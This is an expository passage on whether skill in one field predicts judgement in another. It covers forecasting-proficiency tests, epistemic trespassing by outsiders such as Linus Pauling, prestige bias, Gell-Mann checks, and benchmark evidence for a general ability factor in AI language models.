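Tournaments take months, so researchers have tried to measure forecasting skill more quickly. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (2024), a preprint by Himmelstein and colleagues, describes a one-hour test that combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, describes the study behind it, in which 1,194 people took part in up to seven weekly sessions. For each forecasting question, participants predicted a number, such as a price on a future date, by giving five values in increasing order to show how low or high they thought it might be.

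According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, the test explains 75 per cent of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, which means that people's test scores correlated with their accuracy on other forecasts at about 0.87 (√0.75). If both are normally distributed, the test would identify the more accurate of two randomly chosen people about 83 per cent of the time. Intelligence, which correlated with accuracy at 0.22 in the Good Judgment Project, would do so 57 per cent of the time.

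The test includes forecasting questions, so some of the 75 per cent comes from using forecasts to predict other forecasts. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) used only the reasoning tasks, which took about 100 minutes in full. Scores on these tasks correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.71 in a pilot study of 170 people and about 0.67 in the main study, explaining 50 and 45 per cent of the variance.

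These correlations are still about three times as high as the one for intelligence in the Good Judgment Project. The reasoning tests were much longer, and the researchers chose ones they expected to be relevant to forecasting. The participants probably also varied more in ability than a group in which everyone had a degree. Tournament participants had months to look things up and change their minds, so persistence could matter more.

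The concern about the bottom of the scale in the Clovis essay may also apply here. Merkle and colleagues found that most of the tests gave more information about weak forecasters than about strong ones. Someone who misunderstands percentages or answers carelessly will do badly on both the reasoning tasks and the forecasts, and a few hundred such people could produce much of the correlation. At the top, the full test is useful but far from perfect. Of the "superforecasters" studied, who were the most accurate participants in earlier tournaments, about a third scored below the 75th percentile. A physicist and an economist are both likely to be well above the bottom of the scale, in the range where the test is worse at telling people apart.

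*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that some reasoning skills, including sensitivity to base rates and Bayesian reasoning, predicted accuracy even after the researchers allowed for general intelligence. A base rate is how often something happens in general, and Bayesian reasoning means adjusting that figure for new evidence. Suppose rulers of a certain kind lose power in 5 per cent of years, and mass protests are four times as likely in those years as in others. If protests begin, the odds that the ruler will fall rise from 5:95 to 20:95, a probability of about 17 per cent, but people who forget the base rate expect the ruler to fall.

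A related task tests whether people compare proportions or just counts. Nine winning tickets in a hundred may seem better than one in ten, although the chance of winning is lower. Merkle and colleagues found that scores on this task alone, which takes two or three minutes, had a correlation of more than 0.5 with forecasting accuracy.

People can learn some of these skills. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned participants to training in probability, which taught them to start from the base rate (how often similar events had happened) and to average several estimates. The training made them more accurate. This result fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements, since a forecast about Greek debt and one about a nuclear test can both start from a base rate. A physicist who works with probabilities every day may already have the skill, but a novice can't assume that the physicist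 uses it outside the laboratory.

### From politics to other subjects

The Clovis essay raised the question of whether people who are good at forecasting world politics would also be good at forecasting sports results, industrial trends or what the next space probe will find. The Good Judgment Project can answer only part of this, because nearly all its questions were about politics or economics. They included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device, who would win an election in Taiwan and whether bird flu would break out in China. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* adds that the questions generally concerned events more than a month and less than a year away. When Mellers and colleagues grouped the questions by region, by length and by type of answer, people who did well on one group tended to do well on the others, and a single factor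 explained much of the variation each time.

Later research covers more subjects. Setti and colleagues list finance, politics, technology and energy among the topics in the study behind the one-hour test, and Merkle and colleagues also mention popular entertainment. Skill seems to extend across these subjects, though neither list includes sport or scientific discovery.

The questions may be less varied than they look, however. Merkle and colleagues explain that every question in their two studies asked for the future value of something already measured over time. Predicting next month's petrol price and predicting next month's cinema takings are much the same task, because a good answer to either starts from the recent figures and allows for how much they usually vary. Someone could be excellent at both and have poor judgement about a new tax, which has no past figures to extend.

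Questions about policy are also hard to score. A journalist who asks the physicist whether a tax cut would help the economy wants a comparison between two futures, only one of which will happen. The tournament did include conditional questions, such as whether North Korea would carry out another nuclear test if the United Nations extended its sanctions list, and if it did not. Events can settle only one question in each pair. A tournament therefore gives much weaker evidence of whether people understand what their government should do than of whether they can predict what will happen.

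Nobody knows yet whether skill at short-range forecasts extends to the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament designed to look for such a link, which asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about subjects including nuclear weapons, bioweapons and renewable energy. Of its 172 questions, 38 have known outcomes so far, and all 38 are short-range.

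### Specialists and outsiders

Before the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock spent many years scoring forecasts by professionals who commented or advised on politics and economics. According to Mellers and colleagues, some of the questions he posed in 1988 were about events up to five years ahead, such as a peaceful end to apartheid or a coup against Gorbachev. The professionals often struggled to beat simple statistical rules, or even chance. They also forecast events in regions outside their specialities, and did about as well there as the specialists.

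This result is closer to the physicist's situation than anything in the tournaments, but it gives only limited support for listening to outsiders. Tetlock's outsiders were professional observers of politics who had moved to a neighbouring subject, a much shorter distance than from physics to economics. The specialists were also easy to match, as economists are when predicting the stock market, because events up to five years away are so hard to predict. In the Good Judgment Project, where most questions closed within a few months, people who knew more about politics were more accurate.

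Years of professional experience can even leave people worse at some kinds of judgement. Mellers and colleagues cite a study in which intelligence analysts were more susceptible to framing than students, meaning their choices depended more on whether the same risky options were described as gains or losses. This is possibly because analysts often make predictions too vague to score, so they rarely find out when they are wrong. Mellers and colleagues also cite Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who argued that people develop skill only if their field is regular enough to learn from and they get enough practice in it. Physics usually meets both conditions, but newspaper commentary on economic policy probably meets neither.

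Tetlock also found that the professionals who drew on many smaller ideas, whom he called foxes, were less overconfident than the hedgehogs, who explained most events with one big theory. In the Good Judgment Project, the correlation between being a fox and being accurate was only 0.09, but the researchers measured thinking style with a single self-report question. If the difference is real, it could be a problem for the physicist, because physics rewards explaining a great deal with a few principles. Someone who has done this successfully for decades may expect it to work in economics too.

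### Biases that intelligence does not remove

Psychologists measure open-minded thinking as a willingness to look for evidence against one's own beliefs and take it seriously. In the Good Judgment Project, it correlated with three intelligence tests at only 0.08, 0.10 and 0.22. Restriction of range and the shortness of the tests probably lowered these figures. Participants also reported their own open-mindedness, which people may judge poorly. Even so, a novice can't infer from the physicist's intelligence that the physicist is open-minded.

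The opposite of open-minded thinking is myside bias, the tendency to support one's existing views and dismiss evidence against them. Mellers and colleagues cite research by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West that links open-minded thinking to less myside bias and less superstition. Stanovich and West also found that myside bias was nearly unrelated to intelligence, though their evidence came mostly from experiments with university students. A clever person may be better at spotting flaws in arguments but still notice them mainly in the other side's.

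Myside bias matters more in economics than in most of physics, because most adults have political views about taxes and public spending, while few have strong feelings about a particle's mass before anyone measures it. The physicist's record comes from a field where this bias had relatively little opportunity to affect conclusions, and where colleagues could often expose it by repeating the experiment. A novice could learn something by checking whether the physicist has ever reached a conclusion about economic policy that the physicist's own political side would dislike.

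## When should we trust an accomplished outsider?

A physicist who is clever, fair-minded and good at forecasting may still know very little about tariffs. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) discusses experts who are competent in one field but give verdicts in another, where they lack the evidence or the skills to judge well. They remain as confident as they are in their own field. One of the paper's main examples is the chemist Linus Pauling.

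### Linus Pauling and vitamin C

Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954 and later the Peace Prize for his campaign against nuclear weapons. In 1949 he and his colleagues had also shown that people with sickle-cell anaemia have an abnormal form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. That discovery gave readers a better reason than his fame to listen to him about medicine when he published *Vitamin C and the Common Cold* in 1970.

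Pauling claimed that large doses of vitamin C would prevent colds, and later that they would help people with cancer. In 1976 he and Ewan Cameron, a Scottish surgeon, compared 100 dying cancer patients who had taken the vitamin with 1,000 similar patients who had not. Those who had taken it lived more than four times as long on average. But the study did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Two randomized trials at the Mayo Clinic, published in 1979 and 1985, found no benefit.

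Pauling objected that most patients in the earlier trial had already had chemotherapy, and that those in the later one had stopped taking the vitamin too soon. According to Ballantyne, he accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science, while vitamin manufacturers paid for his campaign and made fortunes. (He was not entirely wrong about colds. Later trials suggest that people who take vitamin C every day recover slightly faster, though most of them catch just as many.)

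Pauling probably knew more about the vitamin C molecule than most doctors did, but he seems to have lacked a clinical researcher's distrust of comparisons between patients who were not randomly assigned to treatments. Chemists seldom need that distrust, because pure samples of a compound don't differ from one another the way patients do.

### Evidence and skill

Ballantyne counts someone as an expert in a field only if they have enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Experts can still be wrong. Newton held many mistaken views but was an expert in the physics of his day.

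*On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty*, a reply on an internet forum, applies this definition to two of Ballantyne's other examples. It argues that the biologist Richard Dawkins lacks skill in philosophical argument when he attacks weak versions of religious views, while the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson lacks evidence about what philosophers do when he calls philosophy useless. If that is right, Tyson could improve a good deal just by reading, but Dawkins would also need practice.

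Many questions, which Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, draw on the evidence or skills of several fields. Explaining the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, for example, requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Anyone trained in only one of these is partly an outsider, so trespassing is common among ordinary researchers as well as celebrities.

Whether a government should impose a tariff is a question of this kind. Economists can estimate how it would affect prices, but the answer also depends on how other governments would retaliate, what trade law allows and whose losses matter most. An economist who gives a confident overall verdict may therefore be trespassing too. The physicist still has more to learn than the economist, who already knows the economics.

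Ballantyne argues that experts who realise they have trespassed should become less confident, even if they have learned nothing new about the question itself, because they now know they reached their view unreliably, without some of the relevant evidence or skill. He considers the objection that an expert with reliable methods may be able to ignore other fields, just as a mechanic with a reliable five-minute test for an engine fault can ignore a test that takes several hours. Ballantyne replies that the mechanic has reason to think the quick test is enough, while someone who knows that a question draws on two fields has reason to doubt that one field is enough.

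That reply is less convincing when one field supplies nearly all the relevant evidence, and Ballantyne leaves open how far confidence should fall in any particular case. His advice is also milder than the word "trespassing" suggests. He does not object to experts investigating questions in other fields, provided they do not hold confident views about them. They can also make conditional claims. A physicist might say that if economists are right about how much demand will fall, prices will behave in a certain way, and leave the demand forecast to the economists.

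### Defending a confident view

Experts who want to stay confident outside their field need a reason to think they have done nothing wrong. Ballantyne examines three such reasons and concludes that each is sometimes good but rarely available.

One defence of relying on an outsider's judgement is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. This works against astrology, whose practitioners have skills that other people lack but no reliable way of establishing their claims. It would also work if the other field's evidence could only support the outsider's view, though evidence on disputed questions is usually mixed. Ballantyne's main worry is that outsiders can easily call a field worthless without being in a position to know, since finding out can take so much study that they stop being outsiders.

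Physicists may find this defence especially tempting. *The Limits of Intelligence and Me* quotes Robin Hanson, an economist who first trained in physics, on the attitude he absorbed as a student. Physicists believed they could make faster progress in other fields than the people working there, if progress was possible at all. Hanson suspects that some had tried their own methods on a hard problem for an hour or a week, got nowhere and decided that nobody could solve it, because they did not know other methods existed.

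*Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, by Ballantyne and Dunning, describes a survey that found something similar among the public. People who dismissed scientists' views on subjects such as vaccines and nuclear power mostly knew little about how scientific methods limit what scientists can claim. The survey can't show which came first, since people who distrust scientists may avoid learning about their methods.

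Another defence is that the trespassers' own evidence settles the question. Ballantyne responds that they then need to explain why capable people are still arguing about it. They can't do so for most questions that interest several fields.

Ballantyne expects the most common defence for judging outside one's field to be that the expert's skills carry over. Training in one field generally does little for distant ones, but he describes experiments in which people did use what they had learned on a new task. In a 1941 study, boys shot at an underwater target, which wasn't where it appeared to be because water bends light. Some of them had learned about refraction beforehand. When the experimenters moved the target to a new depth, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others.

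A study of historians is closer to the physicist's case. Samuel Wineburg asked professional historians and high-school students to explain events at the Battle of Lexington from incomplete and inconsistent documents. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other subjects did better than the students. All the historians considered who had written each document and why, which is useful whatever the period. But the historians of other subjects had only moved from one kind of history to another, which is a much smaller change than moving from physics to economics.

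Skills often fail to carry over even when the new problem has the same underlying structure. In one experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve the same puzzle when it was about warfare. People can also apply a familiar method where it does not belong. Researchers included this question among ordinary mathematics problems: "If a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, how old is the captain?" About three-quarters of the middle-school students gave a number. A physicist who applies a familiar equation to an economy may make the same kind of mistake, but the answer will look much more credible.

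Ballantyne concludes that experts need a particular reason to think their skills will work in the new field. Knowing that the two problems share a structure would be a good reason, as it was for the boys when the target was still under water. A record of success in the new field would be better. If a classical pianist who has never studied jazz claims to play it, we ask to hear some. General advice such as "consider both sides" is little use to someone who doesn't know the other side's best evidence, and even a physicist with exactly the right skills would have to read the economics research.

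He adds that trespassers often don't notice any of this. According to the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, recognising a good judgement takes much the same knowledge as making one, so people who lack it tend to overrate themselves. Regression to the mean would produce some of this pattern anyway, because self-ratings correlate only imperfectly with performance. Still, a novice shouldn't take the physicist's confidence as a sign that the physicist has checked.

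### The case for outsiders

The economics blogger Noah Smith, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asks who decides the boundaries between fields. Dawkins had spent at least a decade writing mainly about religion, so he might count as a scholar of it. Ballantyne relies on philosophers of religion when he calls Dawkins an outsider, but sociologists and clergy also study religion. Several of Smith's readers told him that scholars of religious studies regard the philosophers as trespassers.

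Experts generally get their standing from one another, and Smith thinks groups can abuse this. He calls it squatting when people with little expertise keep hold of a subject by vouching for one another. His examples are string theory, whose supporters he says repeatedly promised tests that never came, and a school of macroeconomists whose models he considers badly unrealistic. Physicists and economists outside these groups had criticised them for years, but he thinks the criticism made little difference until it reached the public. If he is right about the macroeconomists, asking only them about a recession would have been a mistake. But cranks make the same accusation against every field that rejects them, so a novice could hardly have known that this one was true.

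Smith also complains that Ballantyne counts the harms of trespassing and ignores the benefits. The mathematician John von Neumann contributed to economics, and William Gosset, who worked for a brewery, contributed to statistics. Nate Silver, a baseball statistician, began forecasting elections and pushed others to improve. Early in the Covid pandemic, the journalist Zeynep Tufekci argued for masks against official advice, and the authorities later changed their position. Smith also cites a study that asked hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to get workers to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group had more novel ideas for the other fields than for its own.

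A novel idea is useful to people who can test it, but a novice deciding what to believe needs one that is likely to be true. Several of Smith's outsiders succeeded in ways that others could check. Anyone could compare Silver's forecasts with election results, and statisticians could work through Gosset's mathematics. Until someone has made such checks, Ballantyne's advice to investigate without becoming confident seems right, and it would not have stopped any of these people from contributing. He suspects that researchers must trespass into other fields to answer most important questions.

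Neither list of names shows how often outsiders are right. People remember Pauling because a great scientist made a public mistake and defended it for years, but they forget the prizewinners who said something sensible about another field, or something mildly wrong that nobody followed up. If 20 famous scientists have been badly wrong outside their fields, the list of cautionary tales will be the same whether 40 or 4,000 ventured out, though the failure rate would be 50 per cent in the first case and 0.5 per cent in the second. Smith's successes have the same problem. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to collect outsiders' claims before anyone knew which were true.

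Some philosophers think that Ballantyne exaggerates how separate fields are. A heart specialist who notices a dangerous dose in a kidney specialist's prescription is judging work in another field, but both doctors learned about the drug in training. On this view, an expert's authority in a neighbouring field depends on how much the two fields overlap on the question at hand, and colleagues on a shared project should start by welcoming each other's objections. This describes hospitals and building sites well. It gives us less reason to trust the physicist on economics, because the two fields share mathematical modelling but hardly any knowledge of how firms, voters or tax offices behave.

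For more distant fields, Ballantyne suggests that a trespasser can get a right of way, or "easement", by asking a colleague in the other field to test the answer. He admits that the trespasser may not know whether the colleague's views are typical of that field. Pauling worked with a surgeon, but the surgeon already believed in vitamin C. A sceptical specialist in clinical trials would have been a better choice.

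### Telling people where expertise ends

The physicist could admit to being an outsider. The philosopher Mikkel Gerken proposes this as a rule for experts, who should make clear that they are not giving expert testimony when their audience might think they are. For example, a specialist in the composition of the atmosphere who is asked about marine life during a television interview on global warming could begin her answer by saying that this isn't her field.

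Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, notes that the rule could mean either that a clear warning makes the trespass acceptable or that it makes the trespass less bad, just as a driver who flees an accident does less wrong if he calls an ambulance. He thinks neither reading is enough in court, where expert witnesses should make no claims outside their expertise that would normally require an expert.

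His main example is the trial of Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV who spat at a guard during an escape attempt in 1988. Texas convicted him of attempted murder, which required an act capable of causing death, although saliva does not transmit HIV. The court had admitted four people as experts on HIV. A specialist in virology testified for the defence that nobody had ever shown transmission by saliva. The other three testified for the prosecution. An infectious-disease doctor said the possibility was low but not zero, and a psychologist and an orthopaedic surgeon said such cases had occurred. An appeals court upheld the conviction because the jury had believed the witnesses who said saliva could transmit the virus.

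Satta doubts that a warning from the psychologist would have helped much. Jurors listen for hours, and they will more easily remember that someone was an expert witness than which statements came with a warning. They also know that judges are supposed to keep inexpert testimony out, so they can reasonably treat whatever they are allowed to hear as expert. Newspapers have no such rule, so Gerken's guideline suits them better, but readers forget warnings too, and a headline has little room for one.

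Satta also thinks judges, lawyers and jurors can often recognise serious trespassing from witnesses' credentials and track records. Levy is more doubtful that novices can use such signs well in an ongoing dispute. Weeks's jurors convicted him even though they could hear how each witness had trained, and the difference between a virologist and an orthopaedic surgeon was plain. One trial can't settle the disagreement, but it shows that having the right information about experts is not always enough.

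### Fields that teach their experts

A virologist knows more than a surgeon about HIV partly because viruses behave in regular ways that people can learn, but some subjects have far fewer regularities to learn. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein, according to McKinsey's *Strategic decisions when can you trust your gut*, concentrated on how intuition helps people in high-pressure work such as firefighting and intensive care. They worked together to find out when professionals' intuitions deserve trust.

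Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, settled on two conditions, a regular field and enough practice in it. Practice teaches most when feedback is quick and accurate. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a broad consensus since the 1990s that people do develop expertise in making decisions, but only under conditions researchers can specify.

Weather forecasting meets both conditions well. Similar patterns of pressure and cloud recur, and someone who forecasts tomorrow's rain finds out tomorrow whether it fell. A daily forecaster can make and check more than 10,000 forecasts in a 30-year career. After 100 days on which they put the chance of rain at 70 per cent, they can count how many were wet. If the 70 per cent figure is right, the count will usually be within about nine days of 70.

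An analyst who predicts politics five years ahead can make a prediction, see the result and learn from it only six times in thirty years. Making many predictions at once helps less than it seems to, because one war or financial crisis may decide most of them. The lessons may also go out of date, since governments change and leaders react to what happened last time. So it is unsurprising that the professionals in Tetlock's early research struggled to beat simple statistical rules when predicting that far ahead.

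The physicist's confidence is a habit formed in the laboratory. If experiments have corrected a physicist's hunches for decades, feeling sure about a question in physics is probably some evidence of being right. Feeling equally sure about a tariff is much weaker evidence, because nothing has ever corrected the physicist's hunches about tariffs. Weak feedback in economics also weakens economists' claim to authority, but it doesn't give the physicist any. On a question where nobody has been able to learn from experience, a novice should doubt confident answers from both.

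### Whom people choose to follow

People may overestimate an accomplished person's judgement in other fields without noticing. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that army officers seemed unable to judge their men's qualities separately. Their ratings of physique, intelligence, leadership and character were more closely correlated than he thought the real qualities could be. He called this a halo because a good general impression of a man seemed to raise all his ratings.

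Good qualities often do go together, but the halo effect leads people, like the officers, to act as if the correlation between two abilities were higher than it is. When we judge the physicist, this has the same result as forgetting about regression to the mean.

Anthropologists have a more favourable explanation for why people follow the successful. Finding out who is good at something takes effort, so a learner can save time by copying people whom others already copy or admire. This tendency is called prestige bias. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White, who developed the theory, suggested that prestigious people also have influence outside the fields where they earned their prestige.

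*Trusting the experts* (Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan, 2021) tested this with 397 people, who took an online quiz in groups of about ten. The quiz had 100 two-choice questions on geography, art history, recognising languages and estimating weights. For each question, people could answer for themselves or copy someone else in the group. In the first 60 questions they could see how well the others had scored on the topic. In the last 40 they could see only how often the others had been copied earlier, which was the experiment's measure of prestige.

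In this second part, people who wanted to copy had to choose between two kinds of information. The table shows which they preferred. The percentages in the third column are calculated from the study's statistical model.

| Information on offer | Preferred | How often | Questions on which people copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige in this topic or in another | This topic | 95% | 18% |
| Prestige in this topic or overall | This topic | 94% | 20% |
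| Prestige overall or in another topic | Overall | 92% | 14% |
| Prestige in another topic or a random ID number | Another topic | 89% | 7% |

People used prestige from another topic when they had no better information, but they were then much more likely to answer for themselves. Both choices were sensible. Being good at art history was some evidence of being good at geography, since scores on different topics correlated at between 0.29 and 0.55. Scores on the same topic were generally better evidence, correlating at between 0.47 and 0.71 across the two parts.

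If anything, people gave too much weight to whether a record was on the same topic. Overall scores on the 60 early questions predicted later geography scores better than scores on the 15 early geography questions did (0.59 against 0.47), because luck affects a longer record less.

The quiz was an easy test in some ways, as Brand and colleagues recognise, because the topics had clear labels and everyone had answered questions on each of them. Someone who knows little about science may think of a physicist and a biologist as both being scientists and ask either about a virus. People may also rely on celebrities because they have no access to a specialist, as in the last row of the table. Unlike someone taking the quiz, a newspaper reader often can't see that a better source exists.

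Brand and colleagues also mention evidence from outside the laboratory. Among the Tsimane, an indigenous people in Bolivia, the men whom others named as important did not know especially much about medicinal plants, but they tended to hold formal positions. In clubs in Cornwall, a person's prestige was unrelated to their score in a quiz that the club took together, but was again associated with formal positions such as captain or secretary. Prestige may therefore be a poor indicator of knowledge in any field, and so a worse guide than the record in F on which the argument from F to D rests.

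### Judging a source by its mistakes

Novices in one field often know another well, and can check what a source says about it. The novelist Michael Crichton noticed that people who find a newspaper article about their own subject full of errors will still believe the next article, on a subject they don't know. He called this Gell-Mann amnesia, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. *Gell-Mann checks* turns this observation into a method for judging a source's reliability on unfamiliar subjects by the errors it makes on a familiar one.

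This reverses the argument from F to D and needs the same kind of link between the fields. The essay says the check works only if the source finds out the truth in much the same way on every subject. A newspaper claims to do this, since the same editors set standards for all its pages. According to the essay, the check applies less clearly to a philosophy teacher who talked confidently about nuclear power and got it wrong. The teacher had never claimed to understand engineering, so the mistake was weaker evidence about the philosophy lessons.

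An example shows how much one bad article should matter. Suppose half of all newspapers are careful and make serious errors in 10 per cent of their articles, while the other half are careless and make them in 50 per cent. Before reading anything, you should expect serious errors in 30 per cent of a newspaper's articles. If the article on your own subject contains a serious error, the chance that the newspaper is careless rises from 50 to 83 per cent, and the expected error rate for its other articles rises to 43 per cent.

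But your subject may be unusually hard for journalists, as *Gell-Mann checks* suggests AI is. If careful newspapers get it wrong 40 per cent of the time and careless ones 60 per cent, the same bad article raises the chance that the newspaper is careless to only 60 per cent, and its expected error rate on other subjects to only 34 per cent. If every newspaper gets your subject wrong, you learn nothing about this one from its error.

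The kind of mistake matters too. Getting a technical detail wrong shows that someone doesn't know the subject. Failing to notice one's own confusion, inventing a source or refusing to accept a correction is more likely to happen again on other subjects, because it reflects how the person works. The novice should also check that it was a mistake, because readers are quick to see errors in articles that contradict their opinions, and a specialist may count a reasonable simplification as an error.

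Checking a source's claims in a field you know is least useful when the source already has a long record in the field that interests you. An economist who hears a celebrated physicist say something foolish about inflation has good reason to doubt the physicist's economics, but has learned very little about the physics, which hundreds of colleagues have examined. Similarly, Pauling's campaign for vitamin C gives us some reason to doubt his views on other vitamins, but little reason to doubt his discoveries about chemical bonds.

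### When an outsider deserves trust

There is good reason to listen to an outsider when the question depends on methods that their field shares with the new one. Historians can assess a document from an unfamiliar period, and physicists can find a mistake in the mathematics of an economic model. A novice should therefore ask the outsider about the part of the question that the outsider's methods can answer, and go to someone else for the rest.

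The outsider should also have spent time on the evidence in the new field. The philosopher Alfred Mele did this when neuroscientists claimed to have shown that free will is an illusion. According to Ballantyne, he learned enough of the science to understand how it bears on the debate, which few philosophers or scientists on either side have done. But spending time on the evidence doesn't guarantee understanding. The surgeon in the Weeks trial had been researching AIDS on her own, and the psychologist told the court that he had spent "a goodly amount" of time on research literature. Neither seems to have had a teacher or an experiment to expose their misunderstandings.

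Feedback is the most valuable condition because it can make up for the lack of the others. If an outsider has a long record of accurate forecasts in D, a novice doesn't need to know how they learned to make them. The outsider must also accept the results. Pauling got clear feedback from two trials and found a reason to reject each. His objections could have been right, but each one narrowed the range of evidence that could have changed his mind.

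When results are slow or unclear, specialists can correct some of the outsider's mistakes that events do not expose. A novice can look for signs that the outsider has engaged with specialists, for example by publishing where they will respond or by changing a claim after criticism. An outsider who disagrees with most specialists should be able to explain what those specialists have overlooked. It is a bad sign if the explanation is that they are all stupid or corrupt, since that would excuse the outsider from answering any of their objections.

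Finally, the outsider should have no strong motive to reach one particular answer. Satta notes that the parties to American lawsuits pay their own expert witnesses, who may be tempted to go beyond their expertise to please whoever hired them. Money from vitamin manufacturers gave Pauling's claims far more publicity than the evidence justified. This doesn't prove that he was insincere, since the manufacturers may have paid him because he already agreed with them. With economic policy the motive is more often political, and myside bias can affect even a physicist with no financial stake in the answer.

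Apart from shared methods, all these conditions concern what the outsider has done in the new field. A physicist who meets them is on the way to becoming an economist, and the physics prize adds little reason to trust their judgement. A journalist with only five minutes could ask the physicist what most economists think about the tariff and why. Someone who can't answer probably hasn't looked at the evidence yet.

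## Do AI systems have a general ability too?

A journalist with five minutes might now ask an AI model about the tariff. Such models write working programs and solve hard mathematics problems, which may lead people to trust them on economic policy, as they trust the physicist. In both cases, the argument from F to D depends on whether abilities correlate. To find out, researchers treat models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method.

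Nearly all the models in this research are large language models, which learn to predict the next word in enormous collections of text. Researchers usually measure their size by the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

### Models as test-takers

Psychologists test people who weren't designed to do well on the tests, but AI developers try to make their models do well on popular benchmarks. They also build each model to improve on earlier ones, as Krakauer points out, and train them on overlapping text from the internet. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adds that companies may release only the models that do well in private testing. Many models are also lightly altered copies of others, so their scores are not fully independent.

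Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They compared the models' scores on 12 tests of mathematics, history, law and ethics, health and everyday reasoning. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance in scores. In people, the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance.

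If we apply the formula we used for the physicist to a model that scores 3 standard deviations above average on one test, its expected score on another is about 2.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.5 for the physicist.

Better measurement explains part of the difference from people. Models don't get tired, so a test can have thousands of questions and luck hardly affects the score. Among the six shortest tests, where luck matters more, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also less varied than a good human battery. Three of them, on ethics, health and miscellaneous knowledge, correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were almost the same test. But in people, even the verbal parts of the Wechsler tests, which are also fairly similar to one another, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

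The distribution of the scores is another reason for caution. On the US history test, the average was 65 per cent and the median 79, and the models seem to fall into two groups, one that could do little more than guess and one that did well. Much of the correlation may come from the difference between these groups. If so, it would be less useful for choosing between two good models.

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" because they could not tell whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the models have already learned to do. An intelligence test needs problems that are new to the person taking it, and a model's training data may have included similar ones. For the journalist, though, achievement might be more useful. The physicist had general aptitude but lacked knowledge of economics, while a language model has probably processed more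 writing about tariffs than any economist could read.

The general factor also appears in newer data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a factor analysis of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. The paper treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, since many of them seem to measure the same thing.

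### What a single score leaves out

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, grouped benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects, and compared how models ranked on them. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (One sentence of Epoch's account swaps the two figures, evidently by mistake.) A model's rank on a coding benchmark is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank on a mathematics benchmark as to its rank on another coding benchmark. However, some of these correlations are based on as few as five models.

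This agreement is Epoch's reason for publishing the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score for each model. The index had a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks in the comparison, but the lowest correlation was only 0.46. The high median is partly automatic, because Epoch builds the index from those benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the data behind the index. The first component had positive weights on all the benchmarks and captured about half the variance, close to the human figure and well below Ilić and Gignac's. It may be lower than theirs because Epoch's benchmarks cover a wider range of tasks, including video, games and operating a computer as well as written questions.

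Only one other component stood out from what random data would produce, and it was borderline. It gave positive weights to tasks where a model acts on a computer, and negative weights to understanding videos and to very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all made by OpenAI, so Epoch calls it "Claudiness".

Anthropic had concentrated on models that can carry out long programming tasks, and its models turned out to be unexceptional at advanced mathematics. A user can therefore learn something about a model from knowing who made it that they couldn't learn from its overall score.

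### Is the general factor getting weaker?

If developers are starting to specialise, correlations between benchmarks should fall. Krakauer looked for such a fall in 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. The table shows his results for the models with scores on all four benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Variance on the first component |
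|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, AI models improved at everything together because companies in 2023 all used the same method, training larger models on more text. Companies later diverged, with some building reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, and others training models specially for code or giving them tools.

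The last row of the table is weak evidence for this account because it covers only four models. Even if the four benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would explain roughly 60 per cent of the variance on average in a group of four models, because so small a sample produces strong correlations by chance. Krakauer says he could not test this group statistically.

He relies more on the fall between the two middle periods. When he added a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, the first component fell from 92 to 77 per cent, with seven models in each period. Seven models are enough to show that each period had a general factor, but too few to show that it weakened. If the true correlation between two benchmarks is 0.9, the correlation in a sample of seven models will often fall anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98.

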